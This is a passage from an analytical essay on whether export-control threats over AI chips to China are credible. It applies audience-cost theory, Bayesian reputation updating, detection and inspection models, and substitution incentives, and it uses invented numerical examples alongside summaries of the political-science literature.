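Some statistical evidence supports this. Walentek and colleagues used a country's democracy score as a stand-in for audience costs and found that threats work better, relative to imposed sanctions, when the sender is a democracy. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* instead estimates the costs country by country, and identifies a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries as important influences on their size.

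The historical evidence is much less favourable. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats that would leave them no way out. Their publics cared more about a policy's results than about whether the leader's actions matched earlier words, and they worried about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Threatened authoritarian governments did not reason about democratic politics as the theory requires. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and reported "little evidence" that audience costs were crucial in any of them (quoted in Quek).

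Defenders of audience cost theory can point to a selection effect like the one that hides successful threats. If leaders expect to be punished severely for bluffing, they won't bluff, and historians will find no examples of the punishment. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the critics' doubts about the theory but think case histories are a poor way to test it.

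Snyder and Borghard's most useful point for export restrictions is that a leader who backs down from a threat can excuse the retreat. The leader can say that the rival's action was not the kind the threat covered, that the rival has made concessions elsewhere, that a milder measure has already carried out the threat, or that a response will come later. An official who allows a chip sale has the same excuses available: the chip falls just below the performance limit, China has eased its own controls, another Chinese firm has just gone on the blacklist, or a better rule is coming.

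The public may not want an excuse when a president backs down from a trade threat. In the survey experiment *Trade Rage*, Americans read about a president who left trade policy alone, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. They disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it. Opinion on export controls may differ, because they don't raise shoppers' prices the way tariffs do. Members of Congress who want a tough policy on China could also object to backing down more than voters would.

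The target can also make it easier for the sender's leader to back down. *Untying Hands* (2021) reports experiments in which a counterthreat, a reassurance or an appeal to shared norms reduced public disapproval of backing down. A target that offers to suspend its own restrictions gives the leader a concession to cite. On this evidence, publicly declaring an export restriction probably commits a leader only weakly to enforcing it, unless powerful people at home wanted the restriction anyway.

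### How non-enforcement changes the target's estimate

Suppose the target thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the sender is resolute. A resolute sender punishes a violation with probability 0.9, because even a determined government lets some cases go. An irresolute one does so with probability 0.2. The target's overall estimate of the chance of enforcement is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

An exporter then ships chips without a licence, and the sender finds out but does nothing. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, compares how likely this was with each kind of sender. A resolute one would have let the violation pass with probability 0.1, and an irresolute one with probability 0.8. The probability that the sender is resolute is now:

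(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.06 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.16

Most of the loss of credibility comes from the first unpunished violation, which halves the target's estimate of the chance of enforcement to about 0.31. A second lowers it to about 0.22. Further violations make little difference because the estimate cannot fall below 0.2, the chance that a sender known to be irresolute will enforce.

Now suppose the sender suspends the rule in exchange for something it wants, instead of ignoring a violation. A resolute sender would accept this trade with probability 0.7 and an irresolute one with probability 0.9. The probability that the sender is resolute becomes 0.42 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.54, and the estimated chance of enforcement falls only to about 0.58. Accepting the trade reveals little because many resolute senders would also have accepted it.

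The difference can determine whether the threat works. The table sets q1 to the estimated chance of enforcement and keeps the earlier values of L = 100, B = 20 and q0 = 0.14.

| What the target has seen | Probability that the sender is resolute | q1 | Expected penalty | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 48 | Refrains |
| One unpunished violation | 0.16 | 0.31 | 17 | Pursues |
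| Two unpunished violations | 0.02 | 0.22 | 8 | Pursues |
| A suspension in a trade | 0.54 | 0.58 | 44 | Refrains |

The last row overstates the sender's threat in two ways. First, a suspended rule withholds nothing, so 0.58 is the target's estimate of what the sender would do if the rule came back. Second, the target has learned that the sender will suspend the rule in exchange for something. Suppose the target is sure that it could offer the same trade again, and that each kind of sender would accept with the same probability as before. A cut-off would then require the sender to refuse the trade and enforce the rule, and the chance of both is only about 0.15. The expected penalty drops to about 1. The sender has kept most of its reputation for resolve, but its threat no longer works, although the target must give something up for each suspension.

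The sender has an obvious reason to describe any retreat as a trade, so its description alone is weak evidence. However, the target knows what it gave up. A resolute sender might well have accepted a valuable concession, but if the target conceded almost nothing, it should treat the suspension more like an unpunished violation.

If a shortage of investigators means that even a resolute government misses most violations, a missed violation is weak evidence about its resolve. This helps the sender little, because the target's choice depends on its chance of being cut off, and that chance is small when the government can't catch violators, however determined it is.

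### Why the most damaging restrictions are hard to enforce

A sender may also fail to enforce a rule because its own firms would lose too much. Bapat and Kwon (2014) model this problem using game theory in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*. Enforcing a sanction stops the sender's firms from selling to the target while foreign competitors continue to sell. This can weaken the sender's industry, so the government has a reason to be lenient with firms that break the sanction.

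Bapat and Kwon conclude that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market. If the share is small, the government can enforce the rule easily, but the target is hardly affected because it buys most of what it needs elsewhere. If the share is very large, a cut-off would hurt the target badly, but the firms would also lose a great deal of business.

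Some invented figures show why. Suppose L rises from 10 to 40 to 90 as the share goes from small to moderate to large, while the chance of enforcement falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.1 because the sender's firms have more to lose. If q0 is zero, the expected penalties are 9, 24 and 9. A target with a B of 20 gives in only to the middle threat, since the restriction that would harm it most if enforced carries the same expected penalty as the mildest one.

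In the model, senders also tend to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success. A sanction costs the sender little when the share is small, but the target can also withstand it easily. If a threat is painful and believable, the target has reason to give in before the sender acts, as in the selection effect.

Bapat and Kwon tested the model's predictions on the TIES data. Morgan and Kobayashi found that senders more often followed through on threats that would hurt the target badly, which seems to conflict with Bapat and Kwon's result. The two findings may be compatible, because imposing a sanction differs from making firms obey it. A government can publish a severe rule to satisfy domestic critics, then grant licenses freely or enforce the rule leniently to satisfy exporters.

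American firms lead the market for advanced AI chips, so a full cut-off would fall near the "large share" end of the model. The licences Commerce approved for Huawei's suppliers show how much business can be at stake. But if customers start leaving as soon as a government announces a rule, its firms' market share shrinks and they have less to lose from later enforcement. This makes the threat more credible, but also gives the target less to fear from it.

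The model also affects what a target should learn from a lapse in enforcement. A government that fails to enforce a restriction on its most valuable export may still enforce one on a product that earns its firms very little, so the lapse is weak evidence of how the government will treat the less valuable product.

### Does a reputation for backing down carry over?

The updating example assumes that the target studies the sender's record. Peterson (2013), in *Sending a Message*, tested this assumption on American sanction threats from 1971 to 2000. He found strong evidence that a target is less likely to give in if the United States recently backed down when another target resisted, and somewhat weaker evidence that it is more likely to give in if the United States recently imposed sanctions on a target that resisted.

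The updating example is lopsided in the same way. From a starting point of 0.62, one unpunished violation lowers the estimate by 0.31, but one punished violation raises it by only 0.19, to 0.81. A failure to enforce is the bigger surprise because the target expected enforcement. A target that began with a low opinion of the sender would learn more from a punishment. Peterson's result may therefore mean that most targets in the period expected the United States to follow through.

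Some scholars doubt that backing down gives a state a reputation for weakness. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) summarises their work before disputing it. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet–American relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They judged its power and its interests in the matter at hand. Jonathan Mercer argues that no reputation for weakness forms because leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances. War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) quotes a Russian foreign-policy editor who made a similar point when asked whether President Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had emboldened President Putin to invade Ukraine. He replied that the two crises were unrelated.

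If Press is right, China would judge a chip ban by what the United States stands to gain from it today and whether Washington can stop the chips, and would ignore how Washington handled earlier threats.

*Revisiting Reputation* replies that this contrast is misleading, because a target often learns about the sender's interests from its past actions. By the time a crisis starts, officials may say only that the opponent doesn't care much about the issue, without mentioning the earlier retreats that led them to think so. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over colonial questions. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would miss this. In the study's statistical tests, countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, although reputations appeared to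 carry over less well from one type of issue to another.

These findings concern military disputes. Peterson's evidence is more relevant because it concerns economic threats, but few of the targets in his period resembled present-day China in size or ability to retaliate. Both sides of the debate would probably agree that failing to carry out a threat matters most when the next case is similar.

Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, gives a reason for this. If a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes, its behaviour in one dispute does not affect how later challengers treat it. A change of president could have this effect on export controls. Suppose the target has seen one unpunished violation but thinks there is an even chance that a new administration will start afresh, with the original 0.6 probability of being resolute. Its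 estimate of the probability of enforcement is then halfway between 0.31 and 0.62, or about 0.47. The expected penalty rises back to about 33, enough to deter a target with a B of 20. By the same logic, a new administration gets less credit for its predecessor's toughness.

### When a declaration signals resolve and changes nothing

A declaration can change the target's beliefs without changing its investment. A rise in q1 changes investment only if q1 crosses the threshold q0 + B ÷ L, where (q1 − q0) × L equals B.

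Suppose the target at first gives only a 0.3 probability to a resolute sender, so that q1 is 0.41. The sender then publishes a costly rule, which a resolute government would be three and a half times as likely to publish as an irresolute one. The probability that it is resolute doubles to 0.6 and q1 rises to 0.62. With L at 100 and q0 at 0.14, the expected penalty goes up from 27 to 48. What the target does next depends on B:

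| Target's B | Before the declaration (penalty 27) | After the declaration (penalty 48) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refrains | Refrains |
| 40 | Pursues | Refrains |
| 60 | Pursues | Pursues |
| 80 | Pursues | Pursues |

All four targets have learned the same thing about the sender, but only the one with a B of 40 changes its plans. The first was already holding back. The third would hold back only if q1 rose above 0.74. No evidence of resolve could deter the fourth, because even a sender known to be resolute enforces with probability 0.9, which makes the penalty 76.

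A declaration can also fail to change investment if it raises q0, the probability that the target is cut off even if it refrains, along with the probability that it is cut off if it pursues the programme. Suppose a resolute sender would cut off a target that refrains with probability 0.8, an irresolute sender would do so with probability 0.1, and pursuing the programme adds 0.1 to either probability. The expected penalty is then 10 before and after the declaration, however much the target learns about the sender's resolve.

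Unchanged investment is therefore poor evidence that the target dismissed a declaration. A cheap-talk announcement that nobody believed and an expensive rule that everybody believed could leave spending on the programme at the same level. But if the programme's expected benefit later fell from 60 to 45, a target that had taken the declaration seriously would stop, because the penalty of 48 would exceed the benefit, while one that had ignored it would face a penalty of only 27 and carry on.

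## Detection and assurance: whether restraint is seen and rewarded

A believable threat can still fail if the sender cannot tell whether the target is holding back. q1 and q0 differ only if the sender notices the programme and treats a target with one differently from a target without one.

### How detection enters the threat

A sender rarely sees a programme directly. It has satellite pictures, sales records and intelligence reports, and at some point its officials decide that these add up to a programme. Call that decision an alarm. Four probabilities then matter:

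- d is the chance of an alarm if the target is pursuing the programme.
- f is the chance of a false alarm if the target is refraining.
- e is the chance that the sender enforces the restriction after an alarm.
- r is the chance that it enforces the restriction without one.

A target that pursues the programme can lose its supplies in two ways. The sender may detect the programme and enforce the restriction, or miss the programme and enforce the restriction anyway. A target that refrains runs the same two risks, with f in place of d:

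q1 = d × e + (1 − d) × r

q0 = f × e + (1 − f) × r

Subtracting one from the other gives:

q1 − q0 = (d − f) × (e − r)

The term d − f measures how well the sender can tell pursuit from restraint, and e − r measures how much the sender's behaviour depends on what it finds. Because the two are multiplied, the threat has no deterrent effect if either is zero.

With d at 0.8, f at 0.1, e at 0.5 and r at 0.1, q1 is 0.42 and q0 is 0.14, the values used in the threat game. With L at 100, the expected penalty is 28, enough to deter a target with a B of 20. Small changes can undo this:

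| Change | q1 | q0 | Expected penalty | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.14 | 28 | Refrains |
| The sender enforces more often without an alarm (r = 0.3) | 0.46 | 0.32 | 14 | Pursues |
| The sender misses half of all programmes (d = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.14 | 16 | Pursues |
| The sender raises the alarm on weaker evidence (d = 0.9, f = 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 16 | Pursues |

When r rises to 0.3, the sender enforces the restriction more often, and a target that pursues the programme is more likely to be cut off. But the risk of being cut off more than doubles for a target that refrains, so refraining protects it much less. Officials can therefore weaken their own deterrent by getting tougher across the board. They can also weaken it by becoming more suspicious, because they then catch a few more programmes but raise many more false alarms.

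All four numbers are the target's estimates. If the target thinks it has hidden its programme well, its estimate of d will be low, whatever the sender claims to know.

### Why a target may not expect to be spared

Schelling thought every threat needs an assurance, though it is often only implied. Someone who says "One more step and I shoot" also promises not to shoot a person who stops. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro quote this passage in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* and argue that later scholars studied the threat and neglected the promise. In the formula, the promise is a low r and care to avoid false alarms.

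A sender that only wants to deter can support its promise by leaving the target alone until the target acts. With compellence, the target must give something up first and then trust the sender not to ask for more. Schelling thought this assurance was harder to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word.

In the bargaining model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017), threats are widely useful because each side would usually accept a range of outcomes rather than fight, and a threat can win it a better deal within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, either because the two sides value a compromise too little or because power is shifting between them.

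The usual worry about advanced technology is that it shifts power, and shifting power creates a commitment problem. The sender would like to promise restraint but will later have a reason to break the promise. In one version of the threat game, the sender gained 30 from slowing the target and lost 20 from enforcement. Suppose the target gives up the programme but keeps growing stronger through ordinary trade, and the sender would gain 25 from holding back this growth. After the loss of 20 from enforcement, the sender still gains 5 by cutting the target off. A target that can work this out will expect r to be almost as high as e, even if the sender was sincere when it made the promise.

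According to Cebul and colleagues, Kydd and McManus rely on audience costs to make assurances believable. Cebul and colleagues doubt that these costs are a strong enough signal. Few American voters would be likely to punish a president for restricting chip sales to China, even if China had kept its side of a bargain.

Cebul and colleagues put more weight on power and past behaviour. A powerful state can easily carry out its threats, but it can also easily punish a target that has complied, so its assurances are less believable unless it has a reputation for restraint. They tested this in a survey that asked Americans to imagine a dispute with China. More power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a history of restraint made its assurances more credible. Participants were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances.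 Because the participants were members of the public judging an invented dispute, the results are better evidence for the reasoning than for what a government would do.

The American record gives targets reason to doubt that Washington will spare a rival that complies. Miller points out in his CNAS commentary that Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, yet severe sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that year, after seeking repeated American assurances, and in 2011 Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal. None of these countries is much like China, but their cases are still relevant.

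In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) calls the general difficulty the assurance dilemma. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to Pauly's book, explains that the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible and severe undermine the assurance that should go with it. Export restrictions have the same difficulty, because a government that hires inspectors and lines up allies makes a cut-off more believable but also shows how quickly it could cut off a target that had done nothing.

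According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. Pauly argues that this is often because their targets fear being punished even if they comply. The success rate alone cannot establish this, since the selection effect and disbelief in the threats could also keep it low.

Lobbying by exporters may give the target some assurance. If the sender's firms would lose a large market when a complying target is cut off, their government has a reason to leave that target alone. But the same lobbying also makes the government less likely to enforce the restriction against a target that goes ahead with the investment. It therefore helps deterrence only if it lowers r, the chance that a complying target is cut off, more than it lowers e, the chance that the restriction is enforced against a target that invests.

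### Threats tied to an act and restrictions meant to hold a rival back

A restriction can deter only if the target's own actions would trigger it. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, proposes using chips to help deter an attack on Taiwan. He wants the United States and its allies to limit sales of chipmaking tools so that China stays dependent on imported chips. China's leaders would then have to expect a severe chip shortage if they started a war.

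An invasion is highly visible, so d is close to 1 and f is close to 0. The expected penalty is then (e − r) × L. If China puts e at 0.7 and r at 0.1, and would lose 100 from a cut-off, the expected penalty is 60.

But Pottinger would restrict the tools whether or not China threatened Taiwan. He calls this policy "constrainment" and compares a China that dominated chipmaking to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. He would keep selling China most chips while preventing it from capturing the market and cutting off others. Withholding the tools helps the chip policy by keeping L high, but it also works against that policy, because China would lose the tools even if it left Taiwan alone and might expect to lose the chips next. If r rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the penalty would drop from 60 to 20, and L would have to triple to make up for it.

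Pottinger thinks chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in a Chinese decision about Taiwan, although the prospect of shortages might make Xi Jinping less confident that China could cope with the consequences of a war.

Some restrictions have no condition that the rival could meet. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". No amount of Chinese restraint could satisfy this aim, because the United States would still want a larger lead even if China slowed its chip programme and the lead grew.

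For a restriction of this kind, e and r are equal, so China's expected penalty for pursuing its programme is zero, even if it puts both at 0.9 and is almost certain of a cut-off. Because the policy cannot deter the programme, it has to work by denial, and its supporters need to show that it withholds something important. Without enforcement, it does not block the programme either.

### Can the sender see the investment?

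*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that can secretly invest in military power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to finish a weapon before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

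A sender of export restrictions can react in the same way, by cutting off a target because it might have a hidden programme. Poor visibility then weakens the threat both by lowering d and by giving the sender a reason to raise r. In the numerical example, halving d to 0.4 reduces the penalty from 28 to 12. If the sender responds by raising r to 0.3, the penalty drops to 6.

#### Why the two sides do not agree on inspections

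The target could remove the doubt by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states seldom do this. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other offers it a better settlement if it refrains. The first state keeps to the deal only if the risk of losing that settlement outweighs the temptation to cheat.

Here is a version with invented figures, leaving out the model's discount for delay. A secret effort costs 2 and has a 20% chance of success in each period. Success would leave the state 60 better off than it would be if the deal collapsed. Cheating for one period is therefore worth 0.2 × 60 − 2, or 10. The reward for refraining is worth 20. The state loses it if the effort succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapons, or if the effort fails and the monitor detects it. With a detection rate of *t*, the expected loss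 is:

(0.2 + 0.8 × t) × 20

This reaches 10 when *t* is about 0.38, so monitoring any better than that will keep the state from cheating. If success were worth 90 instead of 60, *t* would have to be 0.75.

Suppose spies and satellites detect only 20% of failed efforts. The arming state would have to admit inspectors, who would also learn about its other forces and their weaknesses. If a detection rate above 30% revealed so much that the monitor would rather attack or build up its own weapons than keep the deal, no level of inspection would be acceptable to both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the two sides can keep increasing inspections.

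The main example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

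Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for technologies that closely resemble civilian ones, because inspectors have to look harder to tell them apart. They also expect it to be worse in states that keep more secrets near the relevant sites. Both conditions apply to a Chinese AI programme that shares buildings, staff and chips with commercial companies and the military.

#### When ambiguity protects the target

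A target may also prefer to keep the sender uncertain. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a small power that may or may not have advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. It faces a big power that could be a dove (never attacks), a hawk (always attacks) or an opportunist (attacks if confident that the small power is unarmed).

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the big power would never attack, a 10% chance that it would always attack, and a 50% chance that it is an opportunist, which attacks a country it knows is unarmed but not one it knows is armed. If inspections reveal everything, the small power faces a 60% chance of attack if it is unarmed and a 10% chance if it is armed. Without inspections, doubt might deter three-fifths of opportunists, which would make the chance of attack 30% whether or not the small power is armed. Secret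 weapons would still help it in a war but would not make one less likely, so it has less reason to pay for them. Inspections can therefore encourage the arming they are meant to prevent, because the big power cannot promise to spare a country it knows is defenceless.

The model fits export restrictions only loosely, since better chip factories do not hurt a sender the way weapons hurt an attacker. But a sender will be more eager to impose a cut-off if it is sure the cut-off will be crippling. A target that opened its factories to prove it was holding back would also reveal which foreign machines it could not replace. It might reasonably refuse inspection even if it was holding back, and the sender might then wrongly conclude that it was not.

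### How visible is investment in AI?

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to see. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building, while one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

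The largest training sites are well above this limit. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit comes from a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

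Sales records cover more chips than satellite pictures do, but with less detail. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total. Of the chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the suppliers of other data-centre equipment could also help reveal hidden sites.

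Leaving a restriction unenforced may preserve some of the sender's ability to track the target's chip purchases. While Chinese companies can buy chips openly, the manufacturers know roughly how many those companies have bought. Enforcement pushes some demand towards smugglers and domestic chipmakers, whose sales are harder for the sender to follow. Carrying out a threat could therefore make it harder for the sender to tell whether the target is complying with the next one.

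Algorithmic work leaves the fewest traces. A small team can find a way to train a model with less computing power, and outsiders may learn of it only when the model appears. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that a country would have little early warning if a rival could reach a dangerous capability by modestly retraining an existing model instead of doing a large new training run. Better algorithms also make physical evidence less useful, because the same capability fits into a smaller data centre.

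The table below uses invented detection rates to show how much this matters, keeping B at 20 and L at 100. The last column gives the level that e − r must exceed for the threat to work.

| What the sender forbids | d | f | Gap needed between e and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centres | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Buying chips in bulk | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Building small data centres | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
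| Algorithmic research | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so on these figures no threat could deter the algorithmic research. A sender could deter very large data centres even if it enforced the restriction after only a third of alarms, provided it almost never enforced it without an alarm.

Large data centres score high only if the sender's demand concerns the building itself. If the sender objects only to military AI, a satellite picture helps little, because civilian and military projects may share one cluster of chips, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*. If the sender raised the alarm at 95% of the sites with military projects and 85% of those without, d − f would be only 0.10, the same as for algorithmic research.

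#### Detecting a secret project in time

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, consider a world in which countries deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They argue that this works only if a country can detect and respond to a rival's dangerous project within the breakout time, which is how long the rival needs to move secretly from permitted work to a dangerous capability. Outsiders must also be able to monitor the forbidden activity, and each side must know what is forbidden.

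The same requirement applies to a threatened cut-off. Suppose the sender has a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any given month. The chance of discovering it in time is 85% if breakout takes 18 months and 47% if it takes six. With f, e and r at their original values, the expected penalty is 30 for the slow project and about 15 for the fast one, so a target with a B of 20 has reason to give up only the slow one.

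A cut-off also works more slowly than sabotage, because the target can keep using the chips it already has. Once the target has trained and copied a model, withholding more chips does not remove it. The useful warning time for an export restriction is therefore shorter than the breakout time.

#### Monitoring computing power by agreement

Daley applies the transparency–security trade-off to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, monitors might ask for chip inventories, records of how heavily the chips were used and details of the training. From these they could also learn how fast the other country could expand its computing power in a crisis and how its leading laboratories work.

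Better analysis may not make compliance easier to verify, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, including old data that the monitors have kept. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley proposes monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country check what the monitors have collected. He calls this "filterability" and says that whether it would work against a capable state remains conjecture.

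Daley also warns that technical evidence will not determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### Can the target see enforcement?

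Inspections can deter a target only if it has heard of them. Game theorists study this problem with an inspection game. For example, a Chinese buyer can order restricted chips through a middleman, and American inspectors can check the shipment or let it pass. The buyer gains 10 if the chips arrive and loses 30 if inspectors catch the order. A check always uncovers a violation but reduces the American government's payoff by 3, while an undetected violation reduces it by 15.

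If inspectors checked everything, buyers would stop ordering and the checks would be a waste of money. If they checked nothing, buyers would always order. In equilibrium, each side has to be unpredictable:

- Inspectors check 25% of shipments. The buyer's expected gain from a violation is then 0.75 × 10, or 7.5, which equals its expected loss of 0.25 × 30.
- Buyers violate the rule 20% of the time. The expected harm from an unchecked shipment is then 0.2 × 15, or 3, which equals the cost of a check.

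In this game, harsher penalties reduce inspections but not violations. If the buyer's loss triples to 90, inspectors need to check only 10% of shipments, but buyers still break the rule 20% of the time because the government uses the harsher penalty to save money on checks. Halving the cost of a check halves the violation rate to 10%.

The government does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate that buyers can see. If it openly checks 26% of shipments, buyers can expect to lose from any violation, and the government's average cost per shipment falls from 3 to about 0.8. A sender that intends to enforce a restriction therefore has good reason to publicise its inspections and prosecutions.

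A bluffing sender has the opposite interest, because it has to hide that it isn't enforcing the rule. Buyers who wrongly believe inspectors check 30% of shipments will obey even if inspectors check none. An unenforced restriction can therefore deter for as long as the target overestimates enforcement.

It is difficult for the United States to hide a lack of enforcement. Pottinger repeats reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has at times had only two officers to check how buyers in China use American exports. The bureau's budget is public, and buyers find out whether their own orders arrive. When a government formally suspends a rule, it announces that it isn't enforcing it.

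## Why a threat can make the rival invest more in substitutes

The target learns from even a suspended restriction that the sender has considered cutting it off and may try again. It can respond by depending less on the sender, for example by designing its own AI chips, paying a domestic firm to develop chipmaking machines, or helping a supplier in another country to expand. Each of these lowers L, the target's loss from a cut-off.

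### When a substitute is worth its cost

Suppose a substitute costs K and removes a share *s* of the loss. It saves the target s × L if the sender cuts it off, and nothing if the sender doesn't. If q is the target's estimate of the overall chance of a cut-off, the substitute is worth building when:

q × s × L > K

The probability q is q1 for a target that pursues the programme and q0 for one that refrains. Deterrence depends on the difference between q1 and q0, but substitution depends on how high they are.

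With L at 100, B at 20, q1 at 0.42 and q0 at 0.14, as before, and a substitute that costs 15, the target has four options:

| Option | Average payoff | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain, no substitute | −q0 × L | −14 | −14 |
| Refrain, build a substitute | −q0 × (1 − s) × L − K | −22 | −20.6 |
| Pursue, no substitute | B − q1 × L | −22 | −22 |
| Pursue, build a substitute | B − q1 × (1 − s) × L − K | −16 | −11.8 |

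The substitute costs 15 to build. If it removes half of the loss, it saves the target 7 on average if the target refrains, and 21 if it pursues the programme. If it removes 60%, those savings rise to 8.4 and 25.2. In both cases, the substitute is worth building only if the target pursues the programme. At 50%, the target still does best to refrain. At 60%, it does best to build the substitute and go ahead, so deterrence fails. The target's best choice changes at about 55%.

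The threat itself is the same in both columns, and it would deter a target that could not protect itself.

#### A declaration that raises both probabilities

Now suppose *s* is 0.5, so the target is refraining, and the sender makes a new declaration that convinces the target that a cut-off is more likely whatever it does. Both probabilities rise by 0.2, to 0.62 and 0.34. The difference between them is still 0.28, but the payoffs change:

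- Refraining gives −34 without a substitute and −32 with one.
- Pursuing gives −42 without a substitute and −26 with one.

The target now builds the substitute and pursues the programme. At the higher level of risk, it would want the substitute even if it did not pursue the programme. Once it has the substitute, the penalty for pursuing the programme is 14, which is less than the benefit. The threat has therefore led the target to make the investment the sender wanted to prevent. This is most likely when a declaration gives the rival no way to escape the restriction.

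A finished substitute also weakens later threats. The target can't get its 15 back, and with *s* at 0.6, L is now 40 in every future dispute over the same input. A threat with the original probabilities would carry a penalty of only 11, and q1 would have to exceed q0 by more than 0.5 to deter a programme worth 20. A declaration about chips this year could therefore reduce the sender's leverage in a more serious crisis ten years later.

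### Lead times and the value of waiting

The target doesn't have to decide at once. If it waits, it may learn whether the sender is serious before it spends anything.

Suppose the target is already pursuing its programme, and there is an even chance that the sender is resolute. A resolute sender would cut it off with probability 0.74 and an irresolute one with probability 0.10, which averages 0.42. With *s* at 0.5, starting the substitute now is worth 0.42 × 50 − 15, or 6. If the target can wait a year without being cut off and will know by then which kind of sender it faces, it will build only against the resolute one. Waiting is then worth:

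0.5 × (0.74 × 50 − 15) = 11

Waiting is better because half the time the target avoids paying for a substitute it doesn't need. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Waiting is worth less if the substitute takes a long time to build. If a target that starts late would finish before only half of cut-offs, waiting is worth 1.75, and the target should begin immediately. On these figures, waiting is better only if a late start would still be in time in at least 73% of cases. A government might therefore wait before paying for a replacement that its engineers could finish quickly, such as software, but start immediately on one that takes many years, such as a lithography machine. A suspension with a fixed end date makes this choice easier because it gives the target an idea of how long it has.

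Withdrawing the threat may not stop a target that has already started building a substitute. Before the target spends anything, the substitute is worth building only if the chance of a cut-off is above 30%. After it has spent 10 of the 15, it needs only another 5 to finish, so a 10% chance is enough. If the sender then drops the restriction and the target's estimate falls from 42% to 20%, the target will still finish the substitute, even though it would not have started one at 20%.

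A target that cannot build a substitute in time might start a war instead. Bonfatti and O'Rourke model a country that is catching up with its rivals and depends on strategic imports that those rivals could blockade. In their model, the country may attack before the blockade comes. They offer this as an explanation of why Japan attacked the West in 1941, rather than the West attacking Japan.

### Why countries prepare for threats that no one has made

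The substitution condition treats a substitute as insurance, which pays out only if there is a cut-off. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that it can also pay when no cut-off ever happens. In their model, a dominant country, which they call the hegemon, controls an input that firms elsewhere need. Events happen in this order:

1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and limits for its own firms, and cannot change them later.
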